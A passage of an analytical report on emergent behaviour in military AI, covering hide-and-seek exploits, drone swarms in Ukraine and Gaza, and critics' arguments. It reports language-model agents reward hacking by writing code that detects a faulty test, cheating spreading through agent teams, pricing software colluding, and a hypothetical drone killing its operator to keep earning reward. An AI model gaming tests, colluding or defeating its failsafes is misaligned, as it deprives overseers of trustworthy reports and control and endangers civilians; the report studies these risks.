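The two teams learned by playing each other hundreds of millions of times, and their strategies changed in a recognisable order.

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
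| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers climb into the forts with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies once the hiders learned to lock the ramps, but the seekers surprised them. The seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and "surfed" it to the fort. The designers had accidentally made this possible by letting agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the floor, so an agent that gripped the box underneath it moved the box too. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known its simulator supported some of these strategies.

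The agents also used cruder exploits. Some hiders left the arena, using boxes as shields. The trade site Packt Hub describes seekers that launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle.

The designers had written all the code that made box surfing possible, so in principle somebody could have spotted it. But the seekers had no use for the trick while the ramps were unlocked. A tester who examined them after 200 million games would have found no sign of it and might have concluded that a fort with locked ramps was safe. In competition, the need for a new strategy arises only after the other side has improved.

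Reading the finished policy would not have helped much either, because the default version had 1.6 million adjustable values, none labelled with the behaviour it helps produce. Learning also makes it harder to locate the emergent behaviour. Box surfing arises from the contest between the teams during training, but afterwards it is stored in the policy that every seeker uses in later games.

The sequence of strategies was still fairly robust as long as the researchers varied the arena from game to game. With less variation, fewer strategies appeared. Baker and colleagues also thought their arena too simple to produce more than six. As with Garnier's robots, somebody could make a good guess about the next training run, but only after watching one full run.

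Critics of autonomous weapons worry that the weapons could exploit loopholes in the same way. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone and starts attacking building sites and fireworks. A single machine with a badly chosen reward could do this on its own. Hide-and-seek adds evidence that an opponent can push agents to look for loopholes they previously had no reason to use. It is weaker evidence about real weapons, because box surfing relied on a flaw in the simulated physics and would fail with a real box.

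### Cheating among language-model agents

Language models are also trained before deployment, but they can pick up new behaviour from one another without further training. Companies now deploy them in teams that read and build on each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether such teams spread reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions recorded in advance, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Most of the experiments used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

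Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents therefore either failed or reported the fault. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

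When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights, the numbers set in training, were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the agents had read.

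In the first round, 33% of team members also cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

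Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did when the record showed it had been accepted.

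The largest experiment used twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and this time the record did not show which work had been accepted. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others.

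Tests of single agents can miss this effect. Suppose an engineer measures the 7% rate and then forms a team of sixteen such agents. If they act independently at first, about one should cheat (16 × 0.07 = 1.1), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If that cheat is accepted where the others can read it, most of them may follow in the next round. The 7% rate would then be far too low for the second round, although it was accurate for the first.

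The study has important limits as evidence about weapons. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. But when the 256-agent networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

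A small drone that steers by its neighbours' positions has no record of their work to copy, so Vaid's result hardly applies to it. The result applies more directly to language-model agents that draft plans or write software for a headquarters. If one agent's strike plan left out a required check for civilians and the system still marked the plan as accepted, other agents reading it might leave out the check too. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but Vaid's numbers are a good reason not to rule it out based on tests of each agent working alone.

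### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fall short of the best they could do together, as when the two drones fly 23 kilometres although 11 would have been enough. Hammond and colleagues tested two language models together, one trained on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and one trained on Indian conventions that had them pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without this training. Each model had learned a good rule, but the two rules were incompatible. Drones from two allied countries could have the same trouble if they learned to avoid collisions by turning in opposite directions.

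Conflict, in the report's sense, occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Hammond and colleagues cite tests in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. A military case would be two armed patrols that rush at each other when neither government wants a battle. Hammond and colleagues also cite simulated crises in which language models escalated. This kind of failure cannot occur when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because the two sides have nothing to gain by cooperating. Few wars are like that, since both sides usually want to avoid accidents.

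AI systems that learn may learn to collude, which means cooperating in ways people do not want. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, and where two stations competed, adoption raised their margins by 28%. The researchers who measured this took it as strong evidence that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. A military that uses one AI system to check another's proposals is relying on the two not to collude.

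The cheating in Vaid's networks came from copying. It does not fit neatly into any of these classes, because the agents neither failed to work together nor needed to make a deal. Hammond and colleagues separately list risk factors that can lead to failure, and one of these, network effects, is closer. It means that a small change in a few members or links can alter the behaviour of the whole group.

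### Planned military uses of agentic AI

"Agentic AI" is the current name for systems, mostly built on language models, that pursue complicated goals with little supervision. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, surveys what armed forces want to do with it. Most near-term plans concern office work more than combat.

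The clearest example is Thunderforge, a project for which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded the company Scale AI a contract in March 2025. Its agents are meant to run simulated war games and refine possible courses of action for commanders. Rickli and Knappe expect such agents to examine a problem from different perspectives and debate the options before a person sees them. In that arrangement, as in Vaid's teams, each agent's work becomes part of what the next one reads.

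The US Department of War's 2026 AI strategy calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. China's armed forces are exploring cooperation among multiple agents. Ukrainian manufacturers are reportedly adding language models to drone navigation, so that an operator could tell a drone in ordinary words to enter a building.

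Rickli and Knappe say that, of these uses, partly autonomous cyber attacks have already been demonstrated. They consider automated planning, war-gaming and military software development plausible within one to three years. They put weapons that use agentic AI from start to finish, and swarms that use it to coordinate themselves, more than three years away and call both highly uncertain. One reason is that armed forces need predictable equipment, and these agents are not yet reliable enough.

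Rickli and Knappe report that the US military used the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, in a war against Iran, and that the model proposed and ranked hundreds of targets. As they describe it, this use did not involve a group of agents reacting to one another, so it is poor evidence for or against emergent behaviour.

### Learning before and after deployment

A machine can learn during development and then keep its policy fixed, or it can continue learning in the field. Public discussion of "weapons that learn" often treats these as the same thing, although they pose different problems.

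Research on air combat mostly takes the first approach. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, including a researcher from the Swiss defence procurement agency, trained some policies to fly the aircraft and others to give tactical commands. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025), agents trained with information about the whole battle and then acted independently. With a learned commander policy choosing when each aircraft should attack, manoeuvre or flee, they won 80% of simulated ten-against-ten battles against opponents that made the same choice at random. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) used machine learning only for the part of a simulated pilot that handles the engagement itself, and kept separate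 routines for collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

The great advantage of a fixed policy is that engineers can test the version that will fly. Its behaviour can still vary widely because it responds to the other agents. Vaid's models were fixed, and their rate of cheating went from 7% to 94%. Commanders may also be able to adjust a fixed policy. *UC-PSRO* (2026) describes a simulated drone swarm that can be given new priorities during a mission without retraining. Testing such a swarm under one set of priorities would not show how it behaves under others.

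A fixed policy also goes out of date. Colijn and Podar give the example of a recognition system that stops working well because the enemy has changed uniforms. The evidence is mixed on whether training against a varied opponent helps. *UC-PSRO* compared a swarm trained against an enemy that kept adapting with one trained against an enemy that followed a fixed script. With the amount of training used, the two swarms showed no statistically clear difference in how easily a new opponent could exploit them.

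Learning in the field could keep a swarm up to date, but every update would replace a tested machine with an untested one. If fifty drones each learned from their own experience, they would soon have fifty different policies. If they pooled what they learned, one bad lesson would reach all fifty, and they would tend to fail together. An enemy could also corrupt the learning, for instance by parading decoys until the drones learned to ignore real tanks. Colijn and Podar warn that such weapons might change beyond what their operators can monitor. For adaptive systems in general, Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the size and frequency of updates and returning to an earlier strategy if behaviour crosses a set threshold. A military could also retrain the policy at home on data from the field and test the new version before using it, which is slower but avoids most of these problems.

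Rickli and Knappe report that the vast majority of AI in deployed weapons is rules-based, so it has not learned its behaviour. The known weapons with learned parts seem to have done their learning before combat. Some of the drones Ukraine sent against Russian bombers in June 2025 had allegedly learned to recognise weak spots from pictures of Russian aircraft and from museum pieces. There is no good public evidence that any weapon in service keeps learning in combat, though armed forces publish little about their software.

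## Do military swarms behave this way today?

Armed forces have flown more than a hundred small drones together in a test and have sent much smaller groups into combat. These groups coordinate to some degree, but little public evidence suggests that any of them behaves in ways its designers did not plan. Most of what outsiders know comes from manufacturers and defence ministries, which have an interest in making their drones sound intelligent.

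Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian defence news site, stresses that a mass launch is not a swarm. The two can look alike from the ground, but if the enemy shoots down one drone, a swarm can divide the lost drone's targets among the others, while drones that only follow pre-programmed routes fly on as before.

A group of drones that adapts when one is lost may still show no emergence, because a computer at headquarters might be reassigning the lost drone's targets to the others.

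### The Perdix test

In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornet jets released 103 small drones called Perdix over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense (2017) credited them with "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". Self-healing means the group closes the gap when a drone drops out. A few drones appeared to crash during the test. According to the Pentagon account quoted by Hälterlein, the rest could rearrange themselves to keep the area covered. The drones also decided together when they had finished one task and could fly on to the next.

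William Roper, who ran the office behind the project, told reporters that the swarm had no leader and that every Perdix communicated with every other, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. Roboticists expect less communication in a swarm, whose members usually sense only their neighbours. If every drone knows where all the others are, each can work out the same plan for the whole group. As long as the messages arrive in time, the group should be easier to predict than a flock of boids.

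The best hint of emergence comes from the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology (2017), which reports that the swarm has no exact plan for performing a task before its release. But this may mean only that the drones plan their routes in flight, as a car's navigation system does when a road is closed. People still chose the tasks, although they gave orders to the group instead of to each drone. Roper also promised that "humans will always be in the loop" (DroneLife, 2017).

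The evidence for Perdix is an official announcement and footage that CBS broadcast on *60 Minutes*. The announcement doesn't include figures on how often the group surprised its engineers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its behaviour was emergent. The announcement is good evidence that a hundred drones could fly as a group without a pilot for each one.

### Israel's drones over Gaza

Israel often gets credit for the first use of a drone swarm in combat, during its fighting with Hamas in May 2021. In two accounts, the swarms found targets and other forces struck them. UAS Vision, a trade site relaying *The Times of Israel*, describes small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza, each watching its own patch of land. When they detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the launch site. United with Israel, an advocacy site, quotes an Israeli commander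 as saying the swarms flew more than 30 sorties, gathering intelligence and helping other drones attack.

It is much less clear how much the quadcopters coordinated. A RealClearDefense article, republished by the French site NAE, calls them a true swarm that made collective decisions, though it notes that little is known about the event. According to Defense Update, Elbit Systems developed the swarms that the paratroopers' drone unit first used. Elbit claims that its swarm has "adaptive, complex, collective behaviours", but Hälterlein warns against taking such claims from developers and militaries at face value.

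Quadcopters need very little interaction to watch separate patches of land. A planner could divide a strip into eight patches before take-off, and each quadcopter could hover over its own without receiving a message from the others. If one crashed and the other seven widened their patches in response to one another, the restored coverage would be emergent, but none of these accounts describes anything like that.

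### Replicator and newer programmes

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous machines cheap enough to lose in battle. Such machines can also operate singly, so buying thousands of them does not produce a swarm. Separate software, called Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, was meant to coordinate them, and the Pentagon announced suppliers for it in November 2024. Hälterlein writes that the software is meant to automatically coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines in several domains, such as air and sea.

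In 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In January 2026, it opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a group of unmanned vehicles. The contracts and the contest are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, but they do not show that a swarm of this size works.

In 2021, the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme also held trials with four bombs designed to collaborate after release. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, the technology collects data about the defences, passes it to the other weapons and adjusts the attack. The four bombs can affect one another's choices, but with so few, testers can simulate many of the possible combinations beforehand.

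*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists military systems using public data from 2019 to 2024. It lists Hivemind, American software whose uses include coordinating drone swarms, as deployed, and the Jetank, a Chinese aircraft meant to carry a swarm of drones, as demonstrated. Neither label shows how the drones coordinate, and drones carried by the same aircraft may not coordinate at all after release.

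In Europe, the Finnish company Patria leads AI-WASP, a swarm project with €45 million from the European Union. Auterion tested a group of drones with its Nemyx software in Germany in December 2025. Helsing claims that several of its HX-2 strike drones can assemble into a swarm. Germany promised Ukraine 4,000 of these drones in November 2024, but that doesn't show that they have ever fought as a swarm.

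Some researchers still regard AI-enabled swarms as a future development. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, write that such swarms may not be "far over the horizon". They ask what an armed drone will do if it loses contact with its swarm. The question matters because behaviour that is sensible for each drone can be bad for the group. Suppose twenty drones have twenty targets, and jamming splits them into two groups of ten. Each group treats the other as lost and sends its drones to the ten most important targets. Those targets then get two drones each and the other ten get none, even though every drone followed its rules.

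### Swarming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence about swarms in combat. Militarnyi concludes that neither side uses true swarms at scale. Russia launches huge numbers of drones with little coordination, while Ukraine coordinates drones in small numbers. One of the Ukrainian examples in the table, on cargo drones, comes from an official statement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). Another is the software of the company Swarmer, described in *NATO Drones* by Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop swarming systems themselves.

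| System | Who coordinates | What the drones exchange | What people decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian multi-drone control | Software that calculates routes for the whole group | The statement mentions secure communications but no bargaining between drones | The destination area; an operator also flies the final minutes | Official statement |
| Swarmer's software | The drones, within a mission set by an operator | Information needed to divide up tasks | The mission, the area and whether to attack | Developers' claims and Militarnyi's analysis |
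| Russian Shahed raids | Planners, mostly through routes set before launch | Usually nothing that changes the group's plan | Targets and routes | Militarnyi's analysis |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Ukrainian planners | Nothing that made them act as a collective | Targets, positions and timing | Militarnyi's analysis |

The number of drones in an attack is a poor guide to whether they act as a group. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used 117 drones against air bases deep inside Russia after eighteen months of preparation. Militarnyi attributes the success to the planning, since the drones did not act as a group.

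Ukraine's cargo system works without any emergence, because its software calculates the drones' routes and keeps them from crossing dangerously. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, while the operator switches between them with a click. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that gives one operator five bombers because people are scarce. Ukraine wants to use fewer pilots and withstand jamming, and central planning can often achieve both.

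Swarmer's software is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. Militarnyi reports that its drones can divide scouting and attack among themselves, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a separate human command for each decision. According to Fink and Westlake, the software uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to help determine which one should continue a mission. If jamming brings down one bomber, the software might replace it with another that was about to attack a second target. A third drone would then have to attack the second target, or it would be left alone. A chain of such changes could produce a result nobody intended, much as one message changed both routes in the hospital example.

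No public report describes a harmful chain of this kind. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how many missions involved several drones or how much those drones decided together. Militarnyi gives group sizes of three, eight and at most twenty-five, and describes the technology as significant but still far from a swarm of hundreds. Fink and Westlake write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack.

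Russia is adding communication between drones to its mass attacks. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russian drones striking Kyiv use mesh networks, in which each drone can pass on messages for others. This makes the radio link harder to break, and a real swarm would also need such communication. But a drone can relay a video signal without changing its course, and in August 2026 Militarnyi found no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds negotiate targets or reorganise an attack after losses.

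Russian drones are also gaining the ability to attack without an operator. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026 and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets by themselves. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier attack, in July 2026, by a drone programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone, which had no link to its operators in flight, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three people. In this account, the attack involved a single drone, so it is evidence of the danger of autonomous weapons but not of emergent group behaviour.

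### The ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported, citing the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) adds that Ukrainian forces later sent human-piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

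Several writers have since called the ten drones a swarm, including Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who goes on to discuss emergent behaviour in AI weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) refers to a "small swarm". But neither account describes the drones dividing up the area, exchanging messages or responding to one another's attacks.

When Kokhanovskyy said "there is no connection to the drone at all", he meant in context that nobody could watch its video or control it. The drones could in theory still have communicated with one another by radio. They more likely hunted separately, because the published accounts consistently describe what each drone's AI did and never mention coordination.

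Ten drones hunting separately can still affect one another a little. If one destroys a truck, the next finds only a wreck. But each drone attacked at most once, so such effects could not build up the way an ant trail does. If all ten ran the same AI model, several might make the same mistake, such as taking tractors for military trucks, but that would be a correlated failure rather than an emergent one.

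The claim that the attack happened comes mainly from Kokhanovskyy, who is in the drone business. Small Wars Journal notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. If the account is accurate, these quadcopters were autonomous weapon systems under this report's definition, but there is no good reason to call them a swarm.

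### Emergent function weapons

Some officers want much more emergence than today's drones show. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), Byrnes and Olson proposed that the military study a class of "emergent function weapons". Both were majors in a US Air Force test squadron, but the views were their own and not official policy.

Byrnes and Olson contrast emergent function weapons with "direct function weapons", such as an ordinary guided missile, which contains all the logic it needs to do its job. In an emergent function weapon, a single device is typically useless, and the useful behaviour appears only when many devices interact. They compare this with ants in a terrarium, where four ants wander about but 40 or 400 may organise themselves.

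Their most detailed example is a network of thousands of small sensors that sit in treetops and test the air for engine exhaust. The sensors gather where they detect it, and when enough have gathered, they signal an aircraft flying at a safe distance. The aircraft uses the signals to map likely enemy positions.

This might work because the group can ignore a single error, much as a Vicsek flock keeps its heading when one member turns the wrong way. Suppose there are ten devices per hectare and they transmit only when a hectare contains thirty. If one faulty detector leads its device to an empty field, there are eleven devices there and none of them transmits. A column of tanks might draw in twenty more devices, bringing the total to thirty, and they would start transmitting. But a coach park also produces exhaust, which could fool most of the devices at once.

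At a minimum, Byrnes and Olson would use the map to direct other sensors, which would then identify the targets. If the devices gathered at a coach park by mistake, little harm would result. In a more ambitious future version, the devices would guide incoming munitions to wherever they had gathered, and the same mistake would be far more dangerous.

Byrnes and Olson write that the performance of such a weapon is "only apparent at runtime", whether in a simulation or in reality. Engineers must therefore run the system to learn what it does. This is very close to Bedau's weak emergence, and here it is a feature of the design. Byrnes and Olson claim four advantages for it:

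1. **Simple devices.** Many weak processors can solve a problem together that none could solve alone. Byrnes and Olson compare this to a market, where buyers and sellers arrive at prices that no individual could calculate.
2. **Less planning.** In a search, people would not have to decide beforehand where each sensor should look, because the search pattern would arise as the devices reacted to one another and to the terrain.
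3. **Growth in numbers.** Designers must plan for large groups from the start. Finding a good design is expensive, but building more devices afterwards should be relatively cheap.
4. **Secrecy.** An enemy who captured a device would find dozens to thousands of unlabelled settings. The reasons for those settings would stay in the laboratory.

The first three advantages are plausible, though Byrnes and Olson offer no working weapon as evidence. Secrecy would hinder investigators as well as the enemy, because a device recovered after a mistaken attack would have the same unlabelled settings for both. The enemy might also learn enough by watching to deceive the sensors without opening a device. For example, if they noticed that the sensors gathered around engines, they could leave a generator running in a field as a decoy.

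Byrnes and Olson expect most weapons to remain direct function, since there is little reason to replace a precision bomb that already works. They call forcing a complex adaptive system into a particular behaviour "intensely difficult". Even a successful design might fail in some environments, and it would need adjustment throughout its service life, possibly including tests in live combat. A weapon against a particular enemy system might require detailed intelligence about that system. They also warn supporters against overselling the idea and expect the public to worry about "killer robots".

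In 2022, they complained that defence contractors were still doing what roboticists had done in the 1970s, adding better sensors and more computing power and looking for the best solution to each part of a task. If they were right, most military autonomy at the time had little emergence designed into it.

### The distance from a self-directed swarm

Today's systems fall well short of the swarms under debate, which would organise themselves in large numbers and choose whom to attack. In Ukraine, the drones that coordinate most closely fly in groups of up to about twenty-five, and their developers say a person approves the attack. The drones known to have chosen their own targets seem to have operated separately. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report, describes autonomous weapons in general as not yet in widespread use.

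There is no good public evidence that any group of drones in combat has both coordinated its own attack and chosen human targets without approval, although a military that had such a group might well keep it secret. Combining the two abilities may not take long. Both already exist in the same war, and much of the remaining work is software if the drones have the necessary radios and processors. Making this work reliably with hundreds of drones is harder, and nobody has publicly shown it in combat.

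## What do critics fear, and does their argument hold?

Critics fear what a group of weapons might do once it can coordinate its own attack and choose its own targets. Michael Klare, an American scholar of peace and security, made this argument briefly and dramatically in *The Nation*. Some steps in his argument follow from emergence, but others need a further cause.

### Klare's argument step by step

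Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It’s Time to Be Worried*, imagines a commander who orders a swarm to destroy every enemy radar and anti-aircraft battery in an area but leaves the method to the machines. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The weapons communicate with one another without human intervention.
2. Together they come up with tactics that nobody programmed.
3. Some of these tactics have results that no commander intended, such as the destruction of vital civilian infrastructure or of communications that also serve nuclear forces.
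4. This provokes escalation, conceivably even to nuclear war.
5. The weapons have orders to return to base if they lose contact with people, but the group overrides those orders and fights on, or even attacks its own side.

Klare presents the later steps as possibilities, several of them phrased as questions, but ends by warning that humanity might not survive.

The first step is already true. The Perdix drones exchanged messages in 2016, and Swarmer's drones do so in Ukraine. Emergence doesn't require messages, since Garnier's robots coordinated through trails of light.

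The second step is also sound. Klare mentions "limited test data" on unconventional tactics without identifying it, but OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would support the point, because the seekers learned to surf on boxes, which nobody had planned. Klare's description of a "group-mind" whose members "jointly elect" their tactics is misleading, though, because it suggests that the danger begins when machines can think. The two drones that crossed a hospital because of the order of two radio messages did no thinking. A military that looked for emergent behaviour only in its most intelligent weapons would miss it in simple ones with a badly chosen rule.

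The third step holds in part. Suppose one of the radars in Klare's example warns the enemy of nuclear attack. A swarm that destroys it has done what the commander ordered, and a human pilot with the same order might have done the same, so the fault lies in the order. Emergence matters when interaction between the drones changes which targets they hit or how many.

For example, suppose a city has ten electricity substations and can lose three without a blackout. Each of forty drones has a main target, and may attack one substation if another drone has already destroyed its main target. In a test with one drone and one destroyed target, the drone would attack a single substation and nobody would lose power. In the real attack, several drones choose overlapping routes, six find their main targets already destroyed and attack substations instead, and the city loses power. Every drone has kept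 to its limit of one substation, but nobody had set a limit for the group. A planner could prevent this by giving only three drones permission to attack substations, which would work even if jamming cut every radio link.

Limits on individual drones therefore help, but together they have to amount to an acceptable limit on the whole group. Interaction recombines actions that the drones can already perform, so if no drone can attack anything outside a fixed area, the group can't either, unless a drone misjudges its position.

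The fourth step depends on people, because a swarm with conventional bombs cannot launch a nuclear missile. A government would have to respond to the swarm's attack by using nuclear weapons. It might do so if it suddenly lost contact with its nuclear forces and believed that a nuclear attack had begun. But an ordinary cruise missile could cut the same cable, and Klare does not estimate how likely any of this is.

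### Could a swarm override its failsafe?

Emergence alone does not let a drone ignore a working failsafe. Something else must also be wrong, most likely a flaw in the design or a safeguard that the drone's learning can affect.

A design flaw could keep a group of drones flying after they lose contact with their operator. Each drone might be programmed to return to base if it receives nothing from the operator for ten seconds. The drones pass the operator's "all well" signal to one another, and each resets its timer whenever it receives a copy. If jamming cuts off the operator, the last signal keeps circulating within the group, so every timer keeps resetting and no drone returns. This involves no decision to rebel, and any one of the drones would have returned if flying alone. An engineer could fix the flaw by timestamping each signal and making old copies expire.

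A system that learns could also defeat a safeguard. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, retell a US Air Force officer's story about a simulated drone that earned rewards for destroying air defences. When its operator kept forbidding attacks, it killed the operator. A badly designed reward could lead to this behaviour, but the story describes no actual test. Willison (2023) reproduces a later correction that describes it as a "thought experiment". Kayser and Pletsch mention that the Air Force denied the test and reply that what matters is that it could have happened. That is a fair warning to designers, but it does not show how often a trained drone would do this.

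How well a failsafe works depends heavily on where engineers put it. If a separate circuit locks the bomb release after ten minutes, nothing the drone has learned can unlock it. A failsafe that is only a written instruction to a language model is much weaker. Most of Vaid's agents broke a written rule once they had seen a teammate break it successfully.

Klare suggests that a swarm might turn on its own side, but this would also require a further cause, such as a failure to recognise friendly forces. The warning about human extinction is a separate argument that depends on machines acquiring "the ability to think on their own", and swarm experiments provide little evidence for or against that.

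### Had nobody raised the matter before?

Klare writes that "neither side in this debate" had addressed emergent behaviour, and that officials in Geneva, Washington and the UN were not yet considering its dangers. Klare is wrong about what people had written. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer set out the argument about escalation in a 2017 article, "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability". They warned that two opponents' swarms could interact in ways nobody had been able to test beforehand.

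A year later, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged armed forces to avoid "unanticipated interaction" between AI systems. According to ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*, he worried most that failures would cascade through the systems that select targets and control fire, until automated systems fought one another by accident.

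Campaigners had also raised the matter. In August 2023, Article 36 (2023), a British weapons campaign group, warned that the speed of interaction between complex autonomous weapons could leave less room for human judgement. In October, four months before Klare's essay, Kayser and Pletsch defined emergent swarm behaviour, described "error cascades" in which one drone's malfunction affects the rest, and recommended that states limit or prohibit such behaviour. They also wrote that unpredictability "might be inherent to emergence". Garnier's robots are a counterexample, because their choice of path was emergent but easy to predict.

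Klare has a better case if the claim is only that emergence had received little attention, since most of the public debate did concern whether a person approves each attack. But Klare undermines the stronger claim by saying later in the essay that many prominent officials were "all too aware" of the risk, and quoting a US government commission as evidence.

### The Commission's warning

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on American strategy. Its final report came out in March 2021, although Klare's essay dates it to February. The chapter that Klare quotes, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, gives three examples of how unintended escalation might occur: systems failing to perform as intended, machines or people misperceiving signals or actions, and "challenging and untested complexities of interaction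 between AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems".

Klare quotes only the last of these and inserts "[that is, emergent behaviors]" after "weapon systems". The brackets mark the words as an addition, but a reader could easily think that the Commission had emergence in mind. The addition is defensible, because emergence does come from interaction. However, the passage begins with a warning that the United States cannot assume other countries will test their weapons properly. This suggests that the Commission meant weapons from different countries meeting on a battlefield, whereas Klare is mostly concerned with a single swarm that invents its own tactics.

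Klare's 2024 essay also shortens the sentence before it, quoting only the Commission's warning that unchecked global use of such weapons risked unintended escalation. The essay omits the first half, which said that properly designed and tested weapons would bring "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit". Klare had quoted both halves in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021). That article also recounts a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts warned the Commission about escalation, so Klare knew that people in Washington had discussed the subject.

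The Commission's view is therefore good evidence that the risk exists but poor evidence of how large it is. The Commission opposed a global ban and concluded that such weapons could comply with the law of war. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter omits the sentence about interaction.

### Wrong targets, friendly fire and failed missions

Emergent behaviour could lead to several quite different harms, though critics often speak of it as one danger. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, mentions escalation, unexpected engagements and the loss of human oversight. In *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) is concerned with civilian protection and accountability as targeting systems become harder to understand. This concern applies to a single targeting program as much as to a swarm. Most of the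 feared outcomes fall into four groups, and the outcomes in each group can also occur without emergence.

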